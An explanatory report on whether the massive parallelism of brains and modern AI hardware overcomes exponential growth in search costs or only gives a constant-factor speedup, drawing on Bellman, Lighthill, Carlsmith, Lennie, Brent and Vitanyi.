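# Massive parallelism in brains and computers: does it escape the curse of dimensionality or only give a speedup?

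## The argument and the rebuttal

A computer with a single processor works serially, performing one operation after another. The brain is massively parallel, meaning that a very large number of units work at the same time. It has about 100 billion neurons, connected by junctions called synapses. Some people think this parallelism explains how brains recognise faces, follow speech and plan ahead, tasks in which the possibilities seem far too many to try one by one. Others reply that parallelism only divides the time a problem takes by some number, and doesn't stop that time from growing exponentially with the size of the problem.

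### The two arguments in steps

The case for parallelism goes like this:

1. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons.
2. The neurons and their synapses all work at once.
3. A machine that takes one step at a time cannot solve problems whose cost grows exponentially, unless the problems are small.
4. Brains deal with such problems every day.
5. Therefore parallelism overcomes the exponential growth.

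The rebuttal is shorter:

1. Parallel hardware carries out the same operations as a serial machine and finishes them sooner.
2. Finishing sooner divides the time by a fixed number, which depends on how many units the hardware has.
3. An exponentially growing cost eventually outgrows any fixed number.
4. Therefore the exponential cost stays, and so do diminishing returns, meaning that each further equal gain in performance costs more resources than the last.

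The case for parallelism is weak where it moves from what brains do to why they can do it. Even if brains solve problems that no serial machine could, parallelism is only one possible explanation. Brains also store a lifetime of experience, start from wiring that evolution shaped, and often settle for an answer that is good enough. Because they settle, the phrase "deal with such problems" is ambiguous. A driver with thirty deliveries can sketch a decent route in a few minutes, but doesn't find the shortest possible route and make certain that it is the shortest. No known method for that second task avoids exponential time in general.

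The rebuttal also has weaknesses. It assumes, reasonably for an adult brain, that the number of units stays fixed as the problem grows. It also ends with two claims that need not both be true, since a task can show diminishing returns even if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially.

### Speedup and growth

The speedup of a parallel machine is the time one processor needs for a task divided by the time the parallel machine needs for it. If one processor takes 100 hours and the parallel machine takes two, the speedup is 50. In the simplest model, a machine with 50 processors has a speedup of at most 50, and usually less, because some processors have to wait for results from others. A multiplier like this, which does not grow with the size of the problem, is called a constant factor.

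Whether a constant-factor speedup matters depends on how the number of operations grows with the problem size *n*. A polynomial number of operations grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². An exponential number is multiplied by a fixed factor each time *n* increases by one; 2ⁿ, for example, doubles. The times below assume a machine that performs a billion operations per second.

| Size *n* | *n*² operations | Time | 2ⁿ operations | Time |
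|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

At *n* = 10 the difference hardly matters. At *n* = 100 no plausible improvement in hardware would make the exponential method practical. A machine a million times faster would only raise the size solvable in thirteen days from *n* = 50 to about *n* = 70.

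Exponential growth can start slowly. A computation that takes 2 to the power *n*/1000 operations on a problem of size *n* grows exponentially, yet it takes only 2 operations at *n* = 1,000 and about 1,000 at *n* = 10,000. The growth would not hinder a brain that never meets larger cases. So a proof that a problem requires exponentially many operations does not settle whether it is hard to solve at the sizes people actually face.

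Exponential computation times often arise because the number of possible combinations grows rapidly as a problem gains parts, which is called combinatorial explosion. For example, ten objects can be placed in ten pigeonholes, one to each, in about 3.6 million ways, and a machine that checks a million arrangements a second can check them all in under four seconds. Twenty objects can be placed in twenty pigeonholes in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, which would take the same machine about 77,000 years to check. The number of arrangements in this example grows even faster than 2ⁿ.

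### Bellman's curse

The American mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in *Dynamic Programming* (1957). Dynamic programming is itself a way to avoid checking every combination, though it does not always succeed.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of money to divide among ten activities, in whole units, and knows what each activity returns for each amount. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide the money. Bellman's method does not try them all. It first works out the best return from activity 1 alone, for every budget from 0 to 100, and stores the results in a table. Then it works out the best return from activities 1 and 2 together for every budget, by trying each possible amount for activity 2 and looking up what activity 1 would earn with the rest. In symbols, with *g*ₙ for the return from activity *n* and *f*ₙ(*x*) for the best total return from the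 first *n* activities on a budget of *x*:

*f*ₙ(*x*) = the maximum, over amounts *y* from 0 to *x*, of *g*ₙ(*y*) + *f*ₙ₋₁(*x* − *y*)

By the tenth activity, the method has examined fewer than 50,000 cases. Trying everything would take about ninety million times as many. The gain needs no extra hardware. It comes from a regularity in the problem, because the best use of the remaining money does not depend on how the firm spent the rest.

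If the firm has both money and labour to allocate, the table needs an entry for every pair of budgets, about 10,000 in all. With six resources it needs about a trillion, because each added resource multiplies the table's size by a hundred. Bellman called this growth a curse, and it was as serious a problem for storage as for computing time. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) described their aim as trading extra computing time, which was expensive, for extra memory, "which does not exist".

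Later writers extended the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to other quantities that grow exponentially with the number of variables, and three are worth distinguishing. In the search form, the quantity is the number of possibilities to examine. In the sample form, it is the number of observations a learner needs, because a fixed amount of data is spread more thinly as variables are added. In the approximation form, it is the number of stored values needed to describe a function to a given accuracy, as in Bellman's table. The argument about the brain usually concerns search, but people switch between forms without saying so, and a faster machine need not help with all of them.

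The curse of dimensionality depends on the method as much as on the problem. In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1997) proved that randomized algorithms escape it for one class of decision problems. This took a different algorithm but no change in hardware.

### Lighthill's report

In the 1970s the combinatorial explosion became the centre of a public dispute about artificial intelligence. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outside view of the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) found twenty-five years of disappointment and identified one general cause, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. By this term Lighthill meant the growth in the number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge as the store gets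 larger.

Lighthill comes closest to the modern rebuttal in a passage on programs that prove mathematical theorems. He reported that the people most involved in that work had watched the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He was not writing about parallel machines, but his remark applies to them too, because the number of operations needed grows exponentially whether the extra speed comes from a faster processor or from a thousand more processors.

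John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of the field, replied sharply in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it. He also argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to need look-ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If McCarthy was right about that, a brain does not escape the explosion just because it is made of neurons, and a brain that copes must have good heuristics.

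Lighthill thought that machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. He attributed the limit on speech to the combinatorial explosion. Phones now recognise both handwriting and speech, so a task can seem to be blocked by the explosion and still have a way around it. This example doesn't settle whether parallelism escapes the curse of dimensionality or only gives a speedup, because the progress relied both on much faster hardware, a good deal of it parallel, and on programs that learn from data. Either side can therefore cite it as support.

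### Who argues it now

The Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo argues in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), an essay adapted from his textbook, that the brain performs so well because it processes information in parallel. A neuron's basic operations are roughly ten million times slower than a computer's, and much noisier, yet a professional tennis player can return a 160-mile-an-hour serve within a few hundred milliseconds. Separate circuits in the retina extract the ball's location, direction and speed at the same time, and the motor cortex sends commands to the legs, trunk, arms and wrist together. Parallelism also improves precision, because a neuron that averages the signals of 100 others, each with independent noise, gets a result ten times as precise as any one of them.

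Luo's claim is about speed and precision. He doesn't discuss exponential growth, so his essay doesn't show that parallelism overcomes it. His averaging example even shows diminishing returns, because precision improves with the square root of the number of neurons. A tenfold gain takes 100 neurons, and a hundredfold gain takes 10,000.

Two preprints go further in crediting the brain's architecture. One is *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), which its host site marks as not peer-reviewed. The gap in its title is between flat silicon chips and the brain's three-dimensional wiring, and does not refer to Bellman's curse of dimensionality. When a neuron fires, it signals about 7,000 other neurons at once, whereas a conventional processor has to write those updates to memory one after another or in batches. By the preprint's estimate, emulating a whole brain would need about 1,400 times the memory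 traffic that a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can handle.

A factor of 1,400 is large, but it is the kind of fixed number the rebuttal describes. Another of the preprint's barriers, the extra data movement that a flat layout forces, does grow with the number of neurons, but only as its sixth root, so doubling the neurons adds about 12 percent. (The preprint gives the sixth root of 86 billion as 660, but it is about 66.) According to the limitations section, a cluster of ten thousand to a million GPUs could in principle get past all the barriers by brute force. None of these barriers grows exponentially. If the figures hold up, they show that imitating a brain on present chips takes a great deal of computing resources, but not that a brain escapes the curse of dimensionality.

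The other preprint, Li's *The Homological Brain* (2025), addresses the curse by name. It argues that a system which worked out every new perception or plan from scratch would face a prohibitively large search, and proposes that the brain avoids this through amortised inference, in which it searches once, stores the result in its connections and reuses it. In a simulated planning task, an agent that stored and reused its solutions needed roughly three to four times less inference than one that searched afresh each time. More interestingly, its advantage over a plain cache of past answers grew as the environment became more complex, which a constant-factor speedup would not do. But the environment had structure that made reuse possible. Li is the only proponent here who addresses Bellman's problem directly, and attributes the saving to memory rather than parallelism. None of the three works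 contains the whole five-step argument.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024), also a preprint, gives the fullest recent statement of the rebuttal. Dean and Naibo are philosophers who work with complexity theory, the study of how the time and other resources needed to solve problems grow. They argue that AI could not make mathematical proofs easy to find, but their treatment of parallel machines can be judged separately from that thesis. In it, they concede more to the proponents than the rebuttal usually does. Theorists study an idealised machine in which every processor may start new processors at each step. If each one starts a single copy of itself, there are two processors after one step, four after two, and 2ⁿ after *n*. Each of 2ⁿ candidate solutions can therefore have its own processor after only *n* steps, so on paper unlimited parallelism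 does overcome the explosion.

Dean and Naibo quote the complexity theorist Peter van Emde Boas, who wrote in 1990 that real devices with unbounded parallelism would involve "severe violations of basic laws of nature". The chips that run today's neural networks multiply matrices (large tables of numbers) in parallel, but only up to a size fixed by the chip's design. Dean and Naibo conclude that such hardware cannot change how running time grows as problems get larger. They don't discuss brains, but the same reasoning should apply, since the number of neurons in an adult brain doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

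### What the evidence has to settle

The dispute therefore comes down to four questions, which evidence can answer separately:

1. How large is the speedup? A count of 100 billion neurons is not yet a speedup of 100 billion, since each neuron is slow and few fire at any one moment.
2. Which costs does it touch? Time is the obvious one. Extra processors may do nothing for a learner that lacks observations, or for a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.
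3. What else might the brain be using? The main candidate is structure, meaning regularities in a problem that let a method skip most of the possibilities, as Bellman's did with the firm's budget. Stored experience and a tolerance for approximate answers are others.
4. Do returns change? A speedup could leave the curve of diminishing returns with exactly the same shape and still carry a brain or a machine a long way further along it.

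## How much the brain and modern computers do at once

The brain's speedup depends on how many operations it performs each second. Estimating that requires the numbers of neurons and synapses and the average firing rate.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to the synapses at its end. At each synapse, the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the strength, or weight, of the synapse. One spike passing one synapse is a synaptic operation, a rough unit of brain computation.

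The current figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, in which researchers counted cell nuclei that carried a protein typical of neurons. No study supports the older figure of 100 billion, which Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found had become accepted around 1991 without a clear source. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, from which Goriely calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the true average. The only other whole-brain study he could find, of five women aged 71 to 84, found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the gap.

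This uncertainty matters little for the speedup, because these figures differ by at most a factor of 1.6, while the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Synapses are hard to count because they can be seen only with an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) found that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

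### What the energy supply allows

Recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, so such recordings probably overstate the average. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked from the energy supply instead. He studied the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and measured energy in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells spend. The calculation goes like this:

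1. Judging by its consumption of glucose, the human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute.
2. About half of that, 1.7 × 10²¹, pays for pumping ions back across cell membranes.
3. Keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of the pumping budget. That leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Each spike needs about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules for pumping, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons.
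5. Dividing the spike budget by the cost per spike and the number of neurons gives about nine spikes a minute per neuron, or 0.16 a second.

Lennie took ten spikes within 200 milliseconds to be a strong signal. That is 50 spikes a second, about 312 times the average rate, so the energy supply can keep only one cortical neuron in 312 signalling strongly at any moment, even if all the others stay silent. That is still about 60 million neurons, but it contradicts the premise that all cortical neurons work at once.

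The estimate depends on scaling up measurements from rat neurons, so Lennie checked how far it could be wrong. Setting every uncertain quantity to reduce the energy used per spike raised the estimated average rate to 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow about one neuron in 53 to signal strongly. A third estimate comes from the visual cortex, where energy use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. That increase would allow between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 to signal strongly.

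The brain can't easily escape this limit by using more energy. On Lennie's best estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes a second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body does. The brain's total energy use also barely changes with mental effort, so a difficult problem doesn't bring all the silent neurons into use. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) also concludes from Lennie's energy budget that cortical neurons are unlikely to spike much more than once a second on average.

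### Synaptic operations per second

The number of synaptic operations per second is the number of synapses times the average firing rate. Carlsmith used a rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, giving most weight to evidence from the brain's energy use. Lennie's figures of 19 billion neurons with 17,500 synapses each give about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the cortex alone.

| Basis | Synapses | Average spikes per second | Synaptic operations per second |
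|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Lennie, best estimate, cortex only | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.16 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Lennie, cheap spikes, cortex only | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.94 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

Lennie's rows cover only the cortex, which holds about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Including the rest of the brain would probably not raise his best estimate to 10¹⁵.

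From here on, this report assumes a round figure of 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second for a human brain. This is the top of Carlsmith's range, so if it is wrong, it is probably too high, which would make the case for parallelism look stronger than it is.

Earlier writers using the same multiplication got results from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, mostly because they disagreed about the number of synapses and the average firing rate. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, assumed in 1999 that each of 10¹⁴ synapses performs 200 operations a second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. Carlsmith considers rates near 200 a second far too high.

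Carlsmith mainly wanted to estimate how much computation a computer would need to do the brain's work. He measured this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. In the simplest model, a synaptic operation takes one floating-point operation, because a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. More detailed models need more. One engineer's lower bound includes 40 operations per spike just to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's best-guess median for the kind of brain model he found most plausible is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He thinks anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ could be enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

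These numbers are uncertain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers can't yet say what matters in 302 neurons, so the right number of operations per synapse in a human brain is largely a guess.

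There is a physical limit, however. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Carlsmith cites a published figure of about 2 × 10²², which rests on a smaller value for the minimum energy.) Even if the brain worked at the 7 × 10²¹ limit, about seven million times the round figure of 10¹⁵, it could handle only about 23 more units of problem size in a search where each unit doubles the work.

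In his Nautilus essay, Luo puts a personal computer at 10 billion elementary operations a second. The round figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is a speedup of 100,000 over a serial processor of that speed, if a synaptic operation is worth about as much as an arithmetic one. The low end of Carlsmith's range gives a speedup of only 1,000. Both are far below 100 billion because neurons are so slow.

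### A hundred steps

The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest synapses take about a millisecond to pass on a signal. Luo concludes that one element of the brain performs at most about 1,000 basic operations a second. If each operation in a chain needs the result of the one before, the chain can't run faster than that, however many other neurons work alongside it.

In the 1980s Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, used these speeds to estimate how many steps the brain takes to do a task. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives the argument with its timings. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons have a basic computing speed of a few milliseconds, so the brain must finish such a task in about a hundred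 steps, one after another. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general.

This is good evidence that the brain is massively parallel, since no program could do much in a hundred serial operations. But the argument applies only to quick reactions. A person who thinks about a chess move for ten minutes has time for a hundred thousand steps or more.

The argument also doesn't show that the total amount of work is huge. At the round figure of 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, the brain could perform 5 × 10¹⁴ in half a second. ResNet-152, an image-recognition program with 152 layers that run one after another, needs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a picture, according to a figure Carlsmith quotes, which is 50,000 times fewer. ResNet-152 only sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, so it does much less than a person looking at a scene.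 But it roughly fits the hundred-step pattern, with few steps and a lot of work in each. A recognition task that looks intractable for a serial program can turn out to need only a modest amount of computation once somebody finds the right program.

Feldman also used the neuron count to argue against the more extravagant designs from his own side. Each eye sends about a million nerve fibres to the brain. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, points out that a visual system with a separate unit to detect a line between every possible pair of points would need a million squared, or 10¹², units, more than all the neurons in the brain. This requirement grows only polynomially, as *n*², yet the brain still has too few neurons for one unit per pair, let alone one for each of an exponential number of combinations.

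Feldman's remedy was efficient coding. A group of 100 units, each either on or off, can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different patterns, far more than the number of concepts anybody has. But the group can form only one pattern at a time, so this does not overcome exponential growth. The group can represent any one of 10³⁰ possibilities without examining the others, just as a car's odometer can show any of a million numbers without a separate dial for each.

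### Parallelism that buys precision

Many neurons working at once need not be working on different things. According to Luo, most quantities in the nervous system have a precision of 1 in 100 at best, because of biological noise. Averaging reduces the noise, as in his example of 100 neurons. If *n* neurons carry the same quantity, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, then

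noise of the average = σ / √*n*

A 32-bit number in a computer has a precision of about 1 in 4 billion. Matching that precision by averaging would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons, about 20,000 times as many as the brain has.

Even the square-root rule is optimistic. Neurons that receive the same inputs share some of their noise, and averaging can't remove the shared part. If any two neurons in the group share a tenth of their noise variance, precision improves by a factor of about three at most, however many neurons are averaged.

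Averaging also reduces the speedup. A hundred neurons that all encode the same quantity produce a single, more precise result, while a hundred precise units could have produced a hundred different results. So the brain's speedup, measured in distinct results, must be smaller than the count of synaptic operations suggests.

### Are computers serial?

The case for parallelism contrasts the brain with a machine that takes one step at a time. Luo wrote in 2018 that computers perform their tasks "largely in serial steps", which was a fair description for most of the twentieth century. He also mentioned the trend toward several processors in one computer, and the chips that run AI systems do much more in parallel than that.

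Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. Its clock ticks about 1.8 billion times a second, so it must complete more than half a million operations per tick. Newer chips are a few times faster, but that barely changes the comparison with the brain. In 2020, Carlsmith listed a chip about a tenth as fast as the H100, priced at around $10,000.

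Companies combine such chips into clusters. By early 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cluster in Memphis called Colossus with about 200,000 H100-class chips, which drew roughly 300 megawatts. Companies have built larger clusters since.

The brain has no central clock, so the table below counts one millisecond, the time of its fastest basic operation, as a step. The estimate of the brain's memory traffic is based on one byte (8 bits) per synaptic operation. Carlsmith thinks that would be precise enough, since most estimates put the information stored at a synapse at under 5 bits. The chip figures are peak rates, which real programs seldom reach.

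| | Brain (round figure) | One H100 | Colossus, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations at once | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Steps per second | 1,000 | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Memory traffic, bytes per second | 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts | 300 million watts |

The brain performs about two million times as many operations at once as a single H100, but each step takes about two million times as long, so both perform about the same number of operations per second. Colossus performs about 100 billion operations per clock cycle, roughly the popular figure for the number of neurons in the brain, and each cycle is far shorter than a spike. Computers therefore now have whatever advantage parallelism gives brains. If 10¹⁵ parallel operations per second were enough to overcome exponential growth, one H100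 would overcome it.

A synaptic operation may do much more than one piece of arithmetic, because dendrites can combine their inputs in complicated ways. Kurzweil once allowed a thousand calculations per synaptic operation for this reason. Multiplying the round figure of 10¹⁵ by a thousand gives 10¹⁸, which Colossus still exceeds by a factor of 200.

### Why both went parallel

Engineers turned to parallel chips because they could no longer make a single processor much faster. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and if voltage rises in step with clock speed, power rises with the cube of clock speed. Doubling the speed of one processor then takes eight times the power, while adding a second processor at the old speed only doubles the power.

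For decades engineers avoided this problem by lowering the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller. By the mid-2000s they could hardly lower it further without transistors leaking current, and faster chips became too hot to cool. Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion ticks a second, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to add more processors.

In the brain, too, many slow units use energy more efficiently than a few fast ones. By Lennie's estimate, a spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Roughly half powers the currents that the spike sets off in receiving neurons, and a third carries the spike along the axon. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the more energy a spike uses compared with staying silent, the smaller the share of neurons that should be active to send the most information per unit of energy. With Lennie's figures, that share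 is about 3 percent. The whole cortex could not sustain even this level of activity at once, so activity has to move from region to region as tasks change.

### What remains different

A synapse in the brain both stores a weight and applies it. The H100 keeps its weights in separate memory chips beside the processor and must fetch them before using them. It can perform about 300 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive, so to run at full speed it must use each number hundreds of times, for example by applying the same weights to a large batch of inputs. Fetching a number from separate memory also takes on the order of a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

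A chip imitating a brain would get little of this reuse, since each spike needs a different set of weights. If each of 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second needed one byte from memory, handling the traffic would take about 300 H100s. (The estimate of 1,400 in *The Dimensionality Gap* would correspond to nearly five bytes per operation.) Storage is a bigger obstacle. At one byte each, 10¹⁵ synapses would fill 1,000 terabytes, the memory of about 12,500 H100s. By Carlsmith's account, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in a large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. One chip can therefore match the brain's rate of arithmetic, but it takes hundreds of chips to match its memory traffic and thousands to match its storage. This advantage is large but fixed, and Colossus has more than enough memory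 and bandwidth to cover it.

The brain also saves work because its synapses do nothing between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. At one spike a second, updating each synapse only when a spike arrives would take a thousandth as many. AI chips usually multiply whole tables of numbers, although some newer designs try to skip the zeros. A serial machine could skip the same work, so this saving doesn't depend on parallelism.

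The brain runs on 20 watts, but its energy efficiency is uncertain because estimates of how many synaptic operations it performs vary widely. At 10¹⁵ a second, each operation uses about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). An H100 running at its peak uses about 700 femtojoules per arithmetic operation, and Colossus about 1,500, since a cluster also has to power its cooling and networks. On these figures the brain is 35 to 75 times as efficient. At Carlsmith's low estimate of 10¹³ synaptic operations a second, each would use 2,000 femtojoules, nearly three times as much as an H100 operation, and the brain would be more efficient only if each synaptic operation did more than an arithmetic one.

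## What parallel hardware does to an exponentially growing search

If the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, it is about as fast as one modern AI chip. Whether that speed can overcome an exponentially growing search depends on how many operations the search needs, called its work, and how many must be done one after another, called its depth.

### Work and depth

The work *W* of a computation is its total number of operations. Its depth *D* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

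Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order, so the work is 1,023. One person keeping a running total would do them in a single chain of 1,023 steps. A team could add the numbers in pairs to get 512 sums, add those in pairs to get 256, and so on. After ten rounds one number remains, so the depth is 10.

Suppose a computation takes *W* operations in total, and the longest chain of operations that must run one after another has length *D*. A machine with *p* processors, each performing one operation per step, needs at least *W*/*p* steps. It also needs at least *D* steps, because extra processors can't shorten the chain.

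The Australian mathematician Richard Brent showed that a simple schedule comes close to these limits, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). Sort the operations into *D* rounds, so that each operation needs results only from earlier rounds. If a round contains *w* operations, *p* processors finish it in *w*/*p* steps, rounded up, which is less than *w*/*p* + 1. Adding this up over all *D* rounds gives the upper limit in Brent's theorem:

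*W*/*p* ≤ time on *p* processors < *W*/*p* + *D*

Summing 1,024 numbers with 64 processors takes 21 steps, within the theoretical bounds of 16 and 26. With 512 processors it takes 10 steps, and adding more processors doesn't make it faster.

If one processor needs *W* steps, *p* processors need at least *W*/*p*, so the speedup counted in steps is at most *p*. Engineers sometimes measure slightly more because a single processor with a large memory spends much of its time fetching distant data, and *p* processors that each keep a share nearby avoid some of that delay. But this extra gain can't exceed the time a signal takes to cross the memory, which grows only as the cube root of the memory's size.

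The work of searching every combination of *n* yes/no variables is 2ⁿ tests. No test depends on the result of another, so they can all run at the same time. The machine can then combine the results in pairs, which takes *n* rounds, so the depth is about *n* plus the length of one test. With 100 variables, the work is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ tests, but the depth may be only a few hundred steps.

Exhaustive search suits parallel hardware about as well as any computation can, and *p* processors finish it nearly *p* times sooner. The difficulty is entirely in the term *W*/*p*, because the total work *W* doubles with each added variable.

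### How far 10¹⁵ operations a second reach

If testing one combination takes one operation, a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can test about 2⁵⁰ combinations in a second. In a century, which has about 3.2 billion seconds, it can test about 2⁸¹. One operation is a generous assumption, since even adding up the length of one delivery route with thirty stops takes about thirty.

If each variable can take ten values instead of two, as when a planner divides every quantity into ten steps, the same machine can search 15 variables in a second and 24 in a century. The table gives the largest problem each machine can finish in one second. The last column is for a method that takes *n*³ operations.

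| Operations per second | Yes/no variables | Ten-valued variables | Size *n* at *n*³ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ (one serial processor) | 30 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (the brain, round figure) | 50 | 15 | 100,000 |
| 10²¹ (a million times more) | 70 | 21 | 10 million |

If a method takes *b*ⁿ operations, hardware that is *s* times faster adds log *s* / log *b* to the largest feasible *n*. If it takes *n*ᵏ operations, the same hardware multiplies the largest feasible *n* by the *k*-th root of *s*. Since a million is about 2²⁰ and equals both 10⁶ and 100³, a million times more hardware adds about 20 yes/no variables or 6 ten-valued ones to an exhaustive search, and multiplies the largest feasible *n* for an *n*³ method by 100.

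Extra time helps in the same way as extra hardware. If all eight billion people alive each tested 10¹⁵ combinations a second for a century, without repeating one another's work, they would cover every combination of about 114 yes/no variables. They could test every black-and-white picture on a grid of ten by ten pixels, but not on a grid of eleven by eleven.

The time needed to solve some problems grows even faster than exponentially. Presburger arithmetic consists of the statements about whole numbers that use addition but no multiplication. As Dean and Naibo recount, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in the 1970s that any method for deciding which of these statements are true takes more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant and *n* is large enough. The bound holds even for idealised machines that always guess right when they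 have a choice. If *c* were 1, a machine with 10¹⁵ operations a second could handle *n* up to 5 in a second, and one a million times faster could handle *n* up to 6.

That result is proved for every possible method. Theorists have no such proof for most of the searches in the dispute, such as finding the shortest delivery route. Every known method for these takes exponential time in the worst case, and theorists strongly suspect that no better one exists. The rebuttal's claim that the exponential growth "stays" therefore applies only to running a given method on parallel hardware, and a better method could still avoid that growth.

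### Hardware that grows with the problem

A speedup is a constant factor only if the number of processors stays fixed as the problem grows. That number is fixed in an adult brain and in a finished chip. But engineers can build a larger machine for a larger problem, and then the speedup grows too, at a rate limited by physics.

In the 1980s some computer scientists hoped that chips could implement tree-shaped machines, in which processors branch again and again until there is one for every combination. Such a machine would seem to finish an exhaustive search in a number of steps proportional to *n*. Vitanyi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, called this an "obscure thought" and gave the following argument against it:

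1. Every processor takes up some minimum volume, so 2ⁿ processors of unit volume fill a volume of at least 2ⁿ.
2. The tightest shape they can form is a sphere. Its radius is the cube root of 3 × 2ⁿ/4π, which grows as 2 to the power *n*/3.
3. Wherever the machine collects its answer, some processors are at least one radius away.
4. No signal travels faster than light, so the time grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *n*/3.

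An exponentially growing search still takes exponential time on parallel hardware. Vitanyi called this "a folklore fact dictated by the Laws of Nature", meaning that people in the field already knew it.

A similar count applies to machines with any number of processors. In time *t*, signals can reach the place where the answer forms only from within a distance proportional to *t*, and so from a volume proportional to *t*³. That volume holds at most on the order of *t*³ processors, and each performs at most on the order of *t* operations. The total work is therefore at most on the order of *t*⁴, so work *W* takes time at least on the order of *W* to the power 1/4. The limit on work drops to the order of *t*³ if every operation gives off some heat and heat can leave only through the machine's surface.

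Hardware that grows as fast as physics allows gives a speedup that is a fixed power of the amount of work. A search through 2ⁿ combinations would still take at least on the order of 2 to the power *n*/4 steps. A larger fixed machine adds a fixed number of variables to the largest problem it can solve, whereas growing hardware could at best solve problems with four times as many variables.

Searching 200 yes/no variables in 2⁵⁰ steps would take 2¹⁵⁰ processors. If each occupied one cubic micrometre, roughly the space per synapse in brain tissue, together they would fill the volume of the Sun. At a billion steps a second, the search would take 13 days.

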